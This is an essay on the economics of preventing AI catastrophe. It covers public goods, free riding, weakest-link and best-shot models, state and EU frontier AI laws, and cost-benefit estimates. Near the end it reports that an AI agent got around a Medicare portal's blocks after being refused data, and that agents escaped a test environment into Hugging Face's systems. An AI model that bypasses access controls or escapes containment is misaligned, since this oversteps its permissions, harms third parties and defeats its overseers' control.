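# AI catastrophe prevention as a global public good, and whether one country's rules only move development abroad

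## Global public goods and national rules against AI catastrophe

An AI catastrophe is mass harm across borders caused by an accident with AI, its misuse or a loss of control over it. A country that makes such a catastrophe less likely protects people everywhere, while its own developers, customers and taxpayers carry most of the cost. Economists call this kind of benefit a global public good, and they expect countries that act separately to supply too little of it. Critics of national AI laws often add that strict law in one country only shifts the most advanced work to rival countries. Both arguments bear on whether a government should act alone, but they rest on different reasoning and need different evidence.

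### Public goods and free riding

A public good is non-rival, meaning one person's enjoyment of it leaves just as much for everyone else, and non-excludable, meaning nobody can keep others from enjoying it, whether they paid or not. A loaf of bread has neither property. Fish in the open ocean are non-excludable but rival, since a fish that one boat catches is no longer available to others. A satellite network is non-rival but excludable, since its owner can block people from using it.

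A global public good benefits people in all countries. No country can be excluded from it, and one country's benefit doesn't reduce another's. Disease eradication is an example. Once a disease is gone, a country that gave nothing to the vaccination campaign is as safe from it as the countries that paid, and its safety takes nothing from theirs. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025) lists eradication alongside a stable climate and a low risk of world-scale war.

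With AI, the public good is a lower probability of catastrophe, though the means of lowering it are often not public goods themselves. Specialist staff, research money and compute (the computing power used to train and run AI models) are rival and excludable, and a company can keep a testing method secret. Blomquist and colleagues add that some safety techniques also make models more capable, which gives a state a reason to keep those techniques to itself. The lower risk is still a public good, because if a developer in one country avoids losing control of a dangerous model, people in every other country are protected too.

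Non-excludability allows free riding, which means enjoying a public good while leaving others to pay for it. In a hypothetical example, a safety law costs the country that adopts it 10 units and reduces expected losses from catastrophe by 4 units at home and 36 in the rest of the world. The total benefit is 40 units, but a government that counts only its own residents rejects the law because their benefit of 4 is less than the cost of 10. In general, if *c* is the cost of the law, *b* the benefit at home and *B* the benefit to all countries together, the world is better off with the law whenever *B* > *c*, but a self-interested government adopts it only when *b* > *c*. Self-interested governments acting alone will therefore not adopt laws for which *b* < *c* < *B*, even though the world would be better off with them.

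A country may supply a global public good whatever others do if it gains enough from doing so. The economist Mancur Olson called a group with such a member a "privileged group." Blomquist and colleagues think great powers may gain enough from AI safety to act this way, but they warn that powers acting without coordination may also set off a race that reduces the benefit.

Free riding occurs among companies as well as among countries. A developer that spends more on safety pays the full cost but gets only a small part of the protection, so it too tends to spend too little. A national legislature can correct this by binding all the developers in its territory, or by taxing them and paying for the good itself. No global government has the power to impose legislation on countries and enforce it, as AI Impacts (2016), a research group that studies the future of AI, notes. A treaty can serve as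 a substitute, but it binds only the states that choose to join, so a government that can stop free riding among its own companies may still free ride on the efforts of other governments.

How much protection the world gets also depends on how national efforts combine. The contributions of *n* countries are *x*₁, *x*₂, …, *x*ₙ, and *X* is the amount of the good they all enjoy.

- Under the summation rule, the amount is the total of all contributions, *X* = *x*₁ + *x*₂ + … + *x*ₙ, as with cuts in greenhouse gas emissions.
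- Under the weakest-link rule, the amount equals the smallest contribution, *X* = min(*x*₁, …, *x*ₙ), as with disease eradication, where one country that fails to vaccinate keeps the disease alive for all.
- Under the best-shot rule, the amount equals the largest contribution, *X* = max(*x*₁, …, *x*ₙ), as with deflecting an asteroid, which one capable country can do for everybody.

The temptation to free ride differs a good deal from one rule to another, and so does the value of one country's acting alone.

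### The laws now on the books

A catastrophe rule is a legal duty on AI developers meant to make an AI catastrophe less likely. It may cover testing, reporting or security, or it may limit training. The rule is unilateral when one country or bloc adopts it without waiting for others to do the same. Several unilateral rules exist, and they mainly cover frontier development, which is the training of the most capable general-purpose models.

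California was the first American state to pass such a law. Its Senate Bill 53, enacted in September 2025, applies to anyone who trains a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and it puts heavier duties on developers whose annual revenue, including that of their affiliates, exceeds $500 million. These large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and comply with it, according to the text in AGORA, a database of AI legislation (*California SB 53*, 2025). They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally. Every developer above the compute threshold must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

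The statute does not require models to reach any set level of safety. According to an analysis for the California Assembly, the bill prescribes no particular standards for the disclosures and requires developers only to explain whether and how they assess and manage catastrophic risk. A developer with a weak framework can therefore comply, as long as it publishes the framework, follows it and makes no misleading statements about it.

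California's law also sets a low threshold for catastrophe. It counts a risk as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve a model helping with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control. A disaster confined to one city would qualify, so the law covers events much smaller than mass harm across borders, and part of the protection it provides is local.

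New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, the RAISE Act, takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version in March 2026. The amendments brought its compute and revenue thresholds into line with California's (Mondaq, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*). New York, like California, requires large developers to publish a safety framework, but its deadline for reporting incidents is 72 hours. The Act covers frontier models that developers build, deploy or operate wholly or partly in New York, so it can apply to companies headquartered elsewhere (National Law Review, *New York RAISE Act*). Penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*), which are small sums for companies above the revenue threshold.

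A third statute, Illinois's SB 315, also takes effect at the start of 2027. The Paypers describes its requirements as similar to California's, but with independent audits of safety compliance added. The audits matter because they let an outsider check whether a developer follows its own framework.

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, binds companies that place general-purpose models on the EU market, wherever they are based. Most providers must produce technical documentation. Providers of models with "systemic risk" must also evaluate and stress-test their models, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The Act presumes systemic risk when training compute exceeds 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The duties have applied to new models since August 2025. They go further than California's because providers must reduce systemic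 risks as well as describe how they handle them.

None of these four laws sets a limit on training. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report from the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, describes the three state laws as providing oversight through transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

The situation in the United States may change. Keith (2026) reported in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* that on 2 December 2026 the states were still acting without comprehensive federal legislation. The administration had tried to override state AI laws through an executive order, a legislative framework and a proposed agency statement. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) points out that none of these is a statute.

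The leading bill in the House of Representatives, the FRONTIER Act, would cover developers above the same 10²⁶ threshold. The version introduced in July 2026 would have barred states from placing new obligations on developers in risk transparency, third-party audits and incident reporting. On 19 November one of the bill's sponsors, Representative Lori Trahan, released an outline of changes that would preserve state laws more protective than the federal one. She had not yet released the full text, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Her Republican co-author had not signed on to the changes, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). If her changes become law, the United States will have a national catastrophe rule, and stricter state rules will still apply. If the original clause returns,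 Congress could replace much of what the states require with a single standard.

### How the public-good description reached AI policy

Writers on AI took the vocabulary of public goods from work on climate, disease and nuclear weapons. In an August 2016 post, AI Impacts applied a classification of global public goods from the economist Scott Barrett's book *Why Cooperate?* to "friendly AI", meaning a safe superintelligence that works for the benefit of humanity. Barrett's classification includes the three rules for combining efforts, under slightly different names. It also includes goods that countries supply by refraining from something, such as using nuclear weapons, and goods that they supply by agreeing on a common standard.

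The post split the problem in two. It compared the technical work of making a superintelligence safe to asteroid defence, which one country might well take on for its own sake. Stopping governments from seizing the benefits for themselves or racing one another to get there first seemed like nuclear restraint, and much harder to secure. The post assumed that governments would lead the development of such systems, though it noted that industry led development at the time. Ten years later, companies still lead frontier development, so a government today acts mostly through the law it applies to them.

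The description gained political weight in September 2024, when Chinese and Western scientists met in Venice for the third of the International Dialogues on AI Safety. Participants in the series include Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao, who have all won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science. Their statement, quoted at length in Gardels's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, warned that loss of control or malicious use could be catastrophic for all of humanity, and called on the world to "recognize AI safety as a global public good". The signatories wanted that recognition to lead to agreements between states on emergency preparedness, a duty on developers to show their domestic authorities that their systems will not cross agreed red lines, and international funds for independent safety research that would eventually amount to a third of spending on AI research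 and development. They based their case on the global reach of the risk and did not work out what any single state would gain or lose by going first.

Other documents of 2024 used the same term for different things. The Manhattan Declaration, from another group of AI experts, treated shared scientific understanding of AI as the public good, while a Chinese working report treated the capacity to govern AI as the public good. Blomquist and colleagues, drawn largely from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and several Chinese institutions, compared these texts in March 2025 and proposed a research agenda rather than choosing one meaning. They also cautioned that describing safety as a global public good could make it seem like everyone's responsibility, and the few companies and states that build frontier models may then find it easier to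 escape theirs. For the economics of a catastrophe rule, the narrow meaning, a lower probability of catastrophe, is the useful one because people abroad receive that benefit without paying for it.

### Two separate claims

Arguments against unilateral rules tend to conflate two claims. One is that a country gains too little from its own rule to justify the cost. The other is that the rule only moves the danger, because developers relocate or competitors abroad do the work instead. Blomquist and colleagues distinguish the two. They treat free riding as a reason states and companies invest too little in safety, and they discuss "regulatory flight", the movement of developers to places with lighter rules, as a separate obstacle to collective efforts.

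The invented figures from before show how the two claims differ. If the free-riding claim is right, the rule works. The country gives up 10 and produces 40 units of protection, but 36 of those units go to people who contributed nothing. If the danger moves abroad instead, the rule produces none of the 40 units, because the same dangerous training run goes ahead in another country. The world may even end up less safe if the developers there are more careless. At full strength, the two claims contradict each other, because other countries cannot free-ride on protection that the rule has failed to produce.

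Weaker versions of the two claims are compatible. Suppose half of the danger that the rule removes at home reappears abroad, which economists call leakage. The world's gain then falls from 40 to 20 and the home country's from 4 to 2. At a cost of 10, the rule still benefits the world overall, but the home country's net loss grows from 6 to 8. Judging whether a country gains too little to act alone requires evidence on how the harm from a catastrophe would fall across countries and what the rule costs. Judging whether the rule would move development abroad requires evidence on where developers can train their models and what rival states do when one country holds its own developers back. A country might have enough at stake to willingly pay the 10 units alone, but its rule could still move development abroad.

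## How national efforts combine in preventing an AI catastrophe

How much one country's law protects the world often depends on what other countries are doing, and how it depends on them varies with whether the summation, weakest-link or best-shot rule applies. The example of a law that costs 10 units and protects the world by 40 left this out. In 1983 the economist Jack Hirshleifer worked out how the three rules change what people are willing to contribute to a public good.

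### The dikes of Anarchia

Brooks's *Weak Links in the Theory of Weakest-Link Public Goods* retells Hirshleifer's story of Anarchia, a low-lying island where each inhabitant builds a dike along his own stretch of shore. If the sea tops the lowest dike, the whole island floods, so everyone has only as much protection as that dike gives. This makes flood protection a weakest-link good. If an islander's neighbour builds only one metre high, he wastes the money he spends on a second metre. He can't free ride either, because if he builds nothing, the sea comes in over his land and floods everyone, including him.

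### One example under all three rules

In a simple model, two identical countries, A and B, each choose a contribution *x* and enjoy the same amount of protection *X*. A contribution of *x* costs *x*², so each additional precaution costs more than the last. Protection of *X* is worth 12*X* − *X*²/2 to each country. At the margin, protection is worth 12 − *X* per unit to each country, and contributing costs 2*x* per unit. A country that considers only its own interests increases its contribution until the marginal gain no longer exceeds the marginal cost.

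Under the summation rule, that point comes at 3 units each, since 12 − 6 = 2 × 3, and total protection is 6. Someone deciding for both countries would count the benefit to both, 2 × (12 − *X*), and have each contribute 4, for a total of 8. Free riding causes the 2-unit shortfall, because each country ignores what its last units are worth to the other.

Under the best-shot rule, A on its own would provide 4 units, since 12 − 4 = 2 × 4. B then has no reason to contribute, because its first 4 units would add nothing and it would have to pay for those before it could add a fifth. Both countries get a benefit of 40, but only A pays the cost of 16. Their combined net benefit would be highest if one of them provided 6 units. The example does not determine which country contributes, and each would prefer that the other did.

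Under the weakest-link rule, A matches whatever B does, up to 4 units. If B stops at 2, A's third unit adds no protection, so A stops at 2 as well. The best joint outcome is 4 units each, and neither country wants to go beyond that. Neither gains by free riding, because a country that cuts its effort reduces its own protection. But any lower level is also stable if both countries choose it, including zero, because neither gains by spending more alone.

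| Rule | Contributions when each decides alone | Protection | Best joint contributions | Protection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summation | 3 and 3 | 6 | 4 and 4 | 8 |
| Weakest-link | equal, anywhere from 0 to 4 | 0 to 4 | 4 and 4 | 4 |
| Best-shot | 4 and 0 | 4 | 6 and 0 | 6 |

Countries that decide separately therefore provide three quarters of the best amount under summation and two thirds under best-shot. Under weakest-link they can provide all of it, if they don't get stuck at a lower level. This matches Hirshleifer's ranking, in which free riding is worst under best-shot and least under weakest-link. The gap between summation and best-shot depends on assuming that each extra unit of effort costs more than the last. Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* assumes instead that every unit costs the same, and under both rules the party with the highest ratio of benefit to cost then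 does all the work.

The good result under weakest-link also depends on the countries being alike. Suppose B gains only two fifths as much from each unit of protection as A does. B now stops at 2, and A, which would have gone to 4, stops at 2 as well. The best joint level is a little over 3. *From weakest-link to best-shot* (Hirshleifer 1985), which corrects a diagram in Hirshleifer's original article, shows a case of this kind. Both sides contribute the same amount, the highest that both are willing to match. If countries' costs differ, adding more countries makes the outcome worse, because the one with the highest cost sets the level for all. Varian concludes that systems governed by the weakest link become less reliable as they gain members.

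The outcome also depends on whether one country can commit before the other decides, for example by passing a law. Under the summation rule, if A commits to 4 units instead of 3, B cuts back from 3 to about 2.7, cancelling about a third of A's extra effort. Under best-shot, once A commits to 4, B contributes nothing. Under weakest-link, if A commits to 4, B has a reason to match it, and Varian shows that when the parties move in turn, the highest outcome is the only equilibrium left. A unilateral rule would be most valuable as an example under weakest-link, even though effort above the minimum adds no protection by itself.

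### Do people behave this way?

Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, had people play contribution games under each of the three rules, either moving in sequence or submitting sealed bids at the same time. The sequential games strongly confirmed the predictions for all three rules. With sealed bids, players got only part of the way to the theoretical ideal, which makes sense for weakest-link games at least, since players couldn't see whether the other side had matched their contribution.

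Hirshleifer's optimism about weakest-link goods is less justified for larger groups. *Leadership by Example in the Weak-Link Game* (Cartwright, Gillet and Van Vugt, 2013) reports that the prediction of efficient contributions held in two-player games, including Harrison and Hirshleifer's, and held fairly well with three players. With more than three, contributions usually fell quickly to the minimum.

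The payoffs in the standard version of the game help explain the collapse. Each player picks a whole number *k* from 1 to 7 and receives 0.6 + 0.2*m* − 0.1*k*, where *m* is the lowest number that anyone picked. If all pick 7, each gets 1.3. If all pick 1, each gets 0.7. A player who picks 7 while somebody else picks 1 gets 0.1, the worst payoff in the game, so picking a high number requires a lot of trust in the other players.

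A simpler game in Brooks shows how fast the necessary trust rises with the number of players. Each player who contributes gives up 1, and everyone receives 2 if all contribute and nothing otherwise. With two players, contributing is worthwhile if the other player is more than 50% likely to contribute. If the players decide independently, each of the others must be more than about 79% likely to contribute in a game of four, and more than about 93% likely in a game of ten.

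Cartwright and colleagues then tested whether a leader could help. In groups of four, one player chose a number publicly before the others did. In a significant number of groups, the leader picked a high number, the others followed, and everyone did better. But efficiency stayed low in most groups, and the researchers blamed the leaders more than the followers. It made no difference whether the leader had volunteered or the experimenters had picked one at random.

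Only a handful of states can build frontier models, so the laboratory games with two or three players are probably the better guide for AI. But players in these games gain nothing by beating each other, whereas the leading AI states are strategic competitors. The games may therefore make matching look easier than it would be between governments.

Brooks makes a more basic objection, that the island doesn't fit the theory built on it. An islander can put a dike around all of his own land, including the inland side, so that his protection no longer depends on his neighbour. On a square island split between two owners, each has a shoreline two sides long and needs three sides of dike to enclose his land. If one owner does this, the other can use the inland dike and build only two sides, making five in all, compared with four for a single dike around the whole island. Acting together still takes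 less building, but a careless neighbour doesn't make the other owner's effort useless.

### Sorting the parts of AI catastrophe prevention

Preventing an AI catastrophe involves several kinds of work, and national efforts don't combine in the same way in all of them. Scott Barrett's classification, which AI Impacts used, adds two types to Hirshleifer's three: mutual-restraint goods, such as the non-use of nuclear weapons, and coordination goods, such as common standards. According to Barrett, agreements are not normally difficult to enforce for best-shot goods, but they are for summation and mutual-restraint goods. Agreements on weakest-link goods are also hard to enforce, unless the countries only need to coordinate. Agreements on coordination goods need no enforcement, but they only work if enough countries take part.

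Blomquist and colleagues sorted AI safety in 2025 with the three original rules only, and the results partly disagree.

| Part of prevention | AI Impacts, using Barrett's types | Blomquist and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Technical safety research | Best-shot | Best-shot |
| Not racing, and not seizing the gains for one country | Mutual restraint | No separate type |
| Basic safety and monitoring wherever AI is in development or use | No entry | Weakest-link |
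| Shared safety standards | No entry for AI; Barrett's own examples of standards come under coordination | Summation |

Technical research is the easy case, because one good solution to a problem, once published, could serve every developer. AI Impacts had in mind the problems of giving a superintelligence acceptable values and keeping it under control. Blomquist and colleagues mention formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a system meets its specification, and methods that keep a system reliable in unfamiliar conditions.

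The best-shot label is still a little too strict for research. *Transnational public goods* (Arce and Sandler, 2001) argues that pure best-shot and weakest-link goods are uncommon among international problems, and describes milder versions. In a "better-shot" good, the largest effort counts most, but smaller ones still help. The paper's example is polio, where the world gained from having both the Salk and Sabin vaccines. A second team working on AI safety could likewise find an error in the first team's method, or a technique that works where the other fails. In one of the paper's numerical games, one country contributes two units and the other still finds it worthwhile to contribute one.

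The larger disagreement is over mutual restraint. Blomquist and colleagues have no separate category for it, and put basic safety and monitoring under the weakest-link rule, with disease control as the comparison. One country can spoil the result for everyone in both cases, but the incentives are very different. In the two-player weakest-link game, a country loses 1 by contributing and gains 2 if both contribute. If its partner contributes, it nets 1 by contributing and 0 by not contributing, so it contributes. But if a country can win a prize of 2 by racing ahead while the other holds back, racing is better than holding back, which still brings only 1. Racing is also better if the other country races, since a country that holds back alone loses 1 and achieves nothing. The game is then a prisoner's dilemma, in which each country does better by racing whatever the other does, although both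 would prefer that neither raced.

So which game a government is in depends on how it weighs the advantage of leading against the added risk of disaster. If it thinks a reckless lead would probably kill its own citizens too, it is in the weakest-link game and needs assurance that its rival will hold back. If it thinks the lead is worth the added risk, assurance will not be enough to make it hold back. Blomquist and colleagues recognise this second possibility elsewhere in their report, describing a prisoner's dilemma between states that fear their competitors will put money into offensive AI instead of safety.

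Preventing theft fits the weakest-link category better. Barrett puts securing nuclear materials in that category, and a model's weights (its trained parameters) are similar because a thief needs only one poorly guarded source. Barrett also includes vessel reflagging, or registering a ship in a country with looser rules, which is the shipping industry's version of regulatory flight.

The sources mean different things by standards. Barrett's examples are standards for measuring time and for building oil tankers and cars, which are in a country's own interest to follow once enough others do. Blomquist and colleagues mean standards for assessing the safety of AI, which they compare to the regulation of chemicals that damaged the ozone layer. An agreement to report test results in the same format is a coordination good that countries have little reason to break, but an agreement to run expensive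 tests before release tempts every country to let its own developers skip them. Catastrophe rules mostly impose expensive duties, which the summation rule describes better because each country that pays for the tests adds to the total.

A single law can fall into several of these categories. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the riskiest general-purpose models to secure them, which is a weakest-link duty if other countries hold equally dangerous models. The Act also requires incident reports, which are closer to summation because each one adds to what regulators know. California requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks, which is closer to best-shot because others can copy the best ones.

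### Is the world only as safe as its least careful country?

The weakest-link description, in which the world's safety equals the smallest national effort, usually doesn't fit accidents. Critics of unilateral rules often rely on it without naming it. They argue that if one careless developer anywhere can cause a catastrophe, strict rules at home achieve nothing as long as some other country has lax ones.

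Suppose that two countries each carry an independent 5% risk of causing an AI catastrophe over some period. The world avoids a catastrophe only if neither country causes one, which has a probability of 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.9025, so the total risk is 9.75%. If one country cuts its own risk to 1% and the other does nothing, the probability of avoiding a catastrophe rises to 0.99 × 0.95 = 0.9405 and the total risk falls to 5.95%. The first country has reduced its own risk by 4 percentage points and the world's by 3.8. Under a strict weakest-link rule, where the world is only as safe as its least safe country, the world's risk would not have changed.

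In general, for national risks *p*₁ and *p*₂, the total is 1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂). Each point that the first country removes from its own risk lowers the total by 1 − *p*₂ points. When the other country's risk is small, the total falls by almost as much as the first country's own risk. If the other country's risk were 50%, the same cut from 5% to 1% would lower the total only from 52.5% to 50.5%. If a catastrophe abroad were nearly certain, the critics would be right, because rules at home could do little to prevent one.

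Hirshleifer proposed a formula for cases between summation and weakest-link. It ranks the contributions from smallest to largest and gives each a weight. Under summation every weight is 1, and under weakest-link the smallest contribution has a weight of 1 and the rest have 0. If one country has a 1% risk of causing a catastrophe and the other 5%, removing one percentage point of risk in the less careful country lowers the total by 0.99 points, and removing one in the more careful country lowers it by 0.95. These weights are very close to summation, but slightly higher for the less careful country. Its next precautions are probably cheaper too, since it hasn't yet taken the easy ones.

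Arce and Sandler call goods of this intermediate kind, where the smallest effort counts most but larger ones still help, "weaker-link" goods. Their numerical games suggest a problem for supporters of unilateral rules. Nobody can free ride under the strict weakest-link rule, but once one country's extra effort provides some protection by itself, the other can benefit without contributing. In one game, the two countries may match each other's effort, or one may do all the work. In another, where further effort brings smaller returns, the only stable outcomes in pure strategies have one country contributing and the other doing nothing. The 5.95% calculation therefore counters the claim that acting alone is useless, but if acting alone helps, other countries have an opportunity to free ride.

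When failures are not independent, overall safety is only as high as safety in the least careful country. Suppose that both countries hold equally dangerous models and that thieves want a copy of either. Any thief able to break into the better-guarded laboratory could also break into the other. If the chance of theft from the weaker laboratory is 5%, the overall chance is also 5%, however well the careful country guards its own laboratory, because the thieves go to the easier target. *The Attack and Defense of Weakest-Link Networks* gives electrical grids and oil pipelines as examples of systems in which the failure of any one component may disable the whole.

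Publication works in a similar way to theft. If one country allows a company to release a dangerous open-weight model, a ban on such releases elsewhere does little to stop a determined group from getting it. Accidents can also be linked across borders. If developers in two countries rely on the same flawed training method, the same circumstances may cause a disaster in both, and fixing the method in one country leaves the danger in the other. The case for acting alone is therefore stronger for accidents with separate causes than for theft or publication.

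Even with theft, the least secure country determines everyone's protection only when countries have similarly dangerous models. If one country's model is much more dangerous than any other, only the security of that model matters, and the country that owns it can improve that security by itself.

Only some countries are links. A country with no developer able to train a dangerous model, and no copy of such a model on its soil, adds nothing to the risk however weak its laws are, so its *p* in the formula is zero. Disease eradication is different, because a virus can survive in any country with enough people to infect. Blomquist and colleagues include more countries, and want basic safety and monitoring in every jurisdiction where AI development or deployment takes place. That makes sense for security and misuse, since a country that only hosts copies of a model can still let them leak, but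 it overstates how many countries must agree before restraint on training does any good. The number of countries that matter will probably grow as training gets cheaper, and a uniformly high minimum standard will then be harder to reach.

Countries outside the circle are still exposed to what happens inside it. On 18 June 2026, an AI agent belonging to the American company OpenAI got into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that OpenAI was running an internal test in which the agent had to find figures on public spending on medicine, and that the agent found a way around the portal's blocks when it was refused some of the information. SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said no personal information appeared to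 have been accessed. OpenAI did not tell the Australian government until 10 September. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* mentions the case alongside others, including a July breach in which OpenAI agents escaped a test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

Richard Marles, Australia's deputy prime minister, called the harm there relatively minor, and nobody can use an intrusion into old health statistics to estimate the odds of a catastrophe. But the incident is direct evidence that a failure during one company's testing can affect a government on the other side of the world. A safety law that bound only Australian developers would not have prevented it.

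Australia could protect itself in some ways on its own, much as a country can build a dike around its own land. The minister for government services, Katy Gallagher, asked for the portal's data to move to a newer, better-protected government platform. Such measures help against intruders who get in through a badly secured website, but they offer much less protection against a pandemic engineered with an AI model's help or an AI system that no one controls.

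### Safety research that also makes models more capable

The best-shot description of research assumes that the country with the best methods shares them, but a state has a reason to withhold techniques that would also make a rival's models more capable. Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2023), in *Safeguarding the safeguards*, find this double effect in alignment work, by which they mean getting AI systems to act as their developers intend. For example, a chatbot that follows its developer's intentions more closely is also a better product.

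Companies already have a commercial reason to pay for safety research that improves their products, so free-riding causes less of a shortage of it than the simple theory predicts. Guest and colleagues conclude that governments and foundations should concentrate on research that reduces risk a lot relative to the usefulness it adds, because companies are more likely to neglect it. But the research companies pay for is also the research they have most reason to keep secret. If every developer keeps its methods secret, the best team's work no longer protects the rest, and each developer is only as safe as its own research makes it.

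More safety research may not make the world safer. Guest and colleagues describe a "dangerous valley", where a system is safe enough for its developer to profit from releasing it but still too dangerous for society. Better alignment may push a system into that valley, because the developer would otherwise have kept it off the market. They also warn that some alignment work could speed up capabilities more than safeguards.

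The objection applies more to some types of work than to others. Blomquist and colleagues think that monitoring tools, testing protocols, incident-response procedures and shutdown mechanisms can be kept fairly separate from capabilities. They don't think this is true of alignment research, improvements in reliability, or methods of supervising systems that people can't easily check. For findings that can't be separated from capabilities, they suggest selective disclosure or trusted intermediaries. Guest and colleagues suggest sharing some findings only with groups that work on reducing risk, perhaps through national AI safety institutes. Either arrangement limits what rivals learn, but it doesn't make developers outside the arrangement any safer.

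A state that keeps a safety method from a rival also leaves itself exposed to the rival's accidents. In the example with independent risks, the careful country has cut its risk to 1% while its rival's is still 5%, for a total of 5.95%. If the careful country shares its method and the rival's risk also falls to 1%, the total drops to 1.99%. Sharing the method therefore lowers the danger to the careful country's own citizens by almost 4 percentage points, about as much as using it at home did. The country has to weigh this benefit against whatever the method adds to the rival's capabilities. A shutdown mechanism probably adds very little, so even a wholly selfish government would have good reason to publish it.

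## How much of the benefit a country keeps

A self-interested government adopts a catastrophe rule only if the benefit at home exceeds the cost, *c*. If the country keeps a share *s* of the world benefit, *B*, that condition becomes *sB* > *c*. As *s* gets smaller, the country rejects more rules that would be worthwhile for the world. There is more than one reasonable way to measure *s*.

### Shares of people and shares of output

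Suppose a rule is worth 100 to the world and costs the country that adopts it 10. The country gains from the rule only if it keeps more than a tenth of the benefit. The table uses rounded current shares of world population and of world output at market exchange rates.

| Country | Benefit kept, by population | Adopts? | Benefit kept, by output | Adopts? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 4 | No | 26 | Yes |
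| China | 17 | Yes | 17 | Yes |
| India | 18 | Yes | 4 | No |
| New Zealand | 0.06 | No | 0.2 | No |

Measuring a country's share of the benefit by output instead of population reverses the answer for the United States, and reverses it in the opposite direction for India. Population is the natural measure if a catastrophe kills people everywhere at the same rate and every life counts equally. But a country pays for a rule in money, so the benefit has to be in money too, and governments usually value a lower risk of death by what their citizens would pay for it. People in rich countries can pay more, and if the amount rises in proportion to income, a country's share of the total benefit equals its share of world output. Output is therefore the more consistent measure for a finance ministry, though it treats a death in India as a much smaller loss than a death in the United States.

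Neither measure will be exact. A cyberattack on payment systems would do the most harm in countries that have stopped using cash, while an engineered pandemic would probably be worst in those with few hospitals.

Equivalently, a selfish government wants a rule only if *B*/*c* > 1/*s*. Using shares of world output, the world benefit has to be about 4 times the cost for the United States and 500 times for New Zealand. Using shares of world population, the American figure is about 25. Each of these figures doubles if half the danger reappears abroad. Pessimists about unilateral rules assume that few rules have benefits that large, while optimists think preventing a catastrophe is worth so much that even a 4% share covers the cost.

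### Shulman and Thornley's calculation

The best-known calculation on the optimists' side comes from Shulman and Thornley's *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* They apply the US government's ordinary cost-benefit method to nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI disasters, and count only American lives. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people.

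Shulman and Thornley base their estimate of the danger mostly on the philosopher Toby Ord, who puts the risk over the next 100 years at 10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for full-scale nuclear war. If the risks are independent, the chance of avoiding all three is 0.90 × 0.97 × 0.95, or about 83%, which leaves a 17% risk for the century. Spread evenly, that is 1.85% per decade. A catastrophe that killed 5 billion of at most 9 billion people would kill any given American with a probability of at least 5/9, so the risk per American is about 1.03% per decade. Some Americans will die of other causes first, which lowers the figure to about 1%. Shulman and Thornley compare this with the risk of dying in a car accident, which is about a tenth as high.

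They then propose a set of measures that they expect to cost less than $400 billion over ten years and to cut the risk of a global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. They value this cut using the value of a statistical life, which is the total amount people would pay for small reductions in risk that add up to one expected death avoided. If 10,000 people would each pay $700 to remove a 1-in-10,000 risk of dying, the value is $7 million. The US Department of Transportation used $7 million as the bottom of its range for 2021 and $11.8 million as its main figure.

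Cutting the world's risk by 0.1 percentage points lowers each American's risk by about 0.055 points. Across 330 million people, that saves 181,500 lives in expectation, worth $1.27 trillion at $7 million each. Shulman and Thornley assume that the government pays the full cost at the start and gets the benefit only after ten years. Discounting at 7% a year, the highest rate that federal guidance calls for, reduces the benefit to $646 billion, still well above the cost. With a cut of 0.5 points, the main estimate of the value of a life and a 3% discount rate, the benefit is about $8 trillion, more than 20 times the cost.

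The same 0.1-point cut would save at least 5 million lives worldwide, so less than 4% of the lives saved would be in the United States. The country would still gain more than it paid.

The weakest step is the estimated cut in risk. Shulman and Thornley defend it by imagining a vast number of worlds like ours and judging that their measures would prevent a catastrophe this decade in at least one in a thousand. They call this a low bar, and it may be, but they don't claim to have measured it. Most of the money would go to vaccines, protective equipment and a system for spotting new pathogens in wastewater, while at most $10 billion would go to AI safety research and governance work, so a government can't infer from the total that a law on AI developers would pay for itself.

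### The same calculation for AI alone

Ord gets his 10% for AI by multiplying a 50% chance that human-level AI arrives by 2120 and a 20% chance of existential catastrophe if it does. At a constant rate, 10% per century is about 1.05% per decade. After multiplying by 5/9 and allowing for deaths from other causes, each American's risk is roughly 0.55% per decade, or 1 in 180. AI therefore accounts for more than half of the 1% that Shulman and Thornley found for all three dangers.

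On their cautious assumptions, each reduction of 0.1 percentage points in the world's risk is worth $646 billion to the United States, whatever the source of the risk. The table shows how much a measure would have to reduce AI risk for the benefit to Americans alone to justify its cost.

| Cost to the US over the decade | Cut in world risk needed | As a share of AI risk, if that risk is 1.05% | If it is 0.1% |
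|---|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | 0.0015 points | 0.15% | 1.5% |
| $100 billion | 0.015 points | 1.5% | 15% |
| $400 billion | 0.062 points | 6% | 62% |

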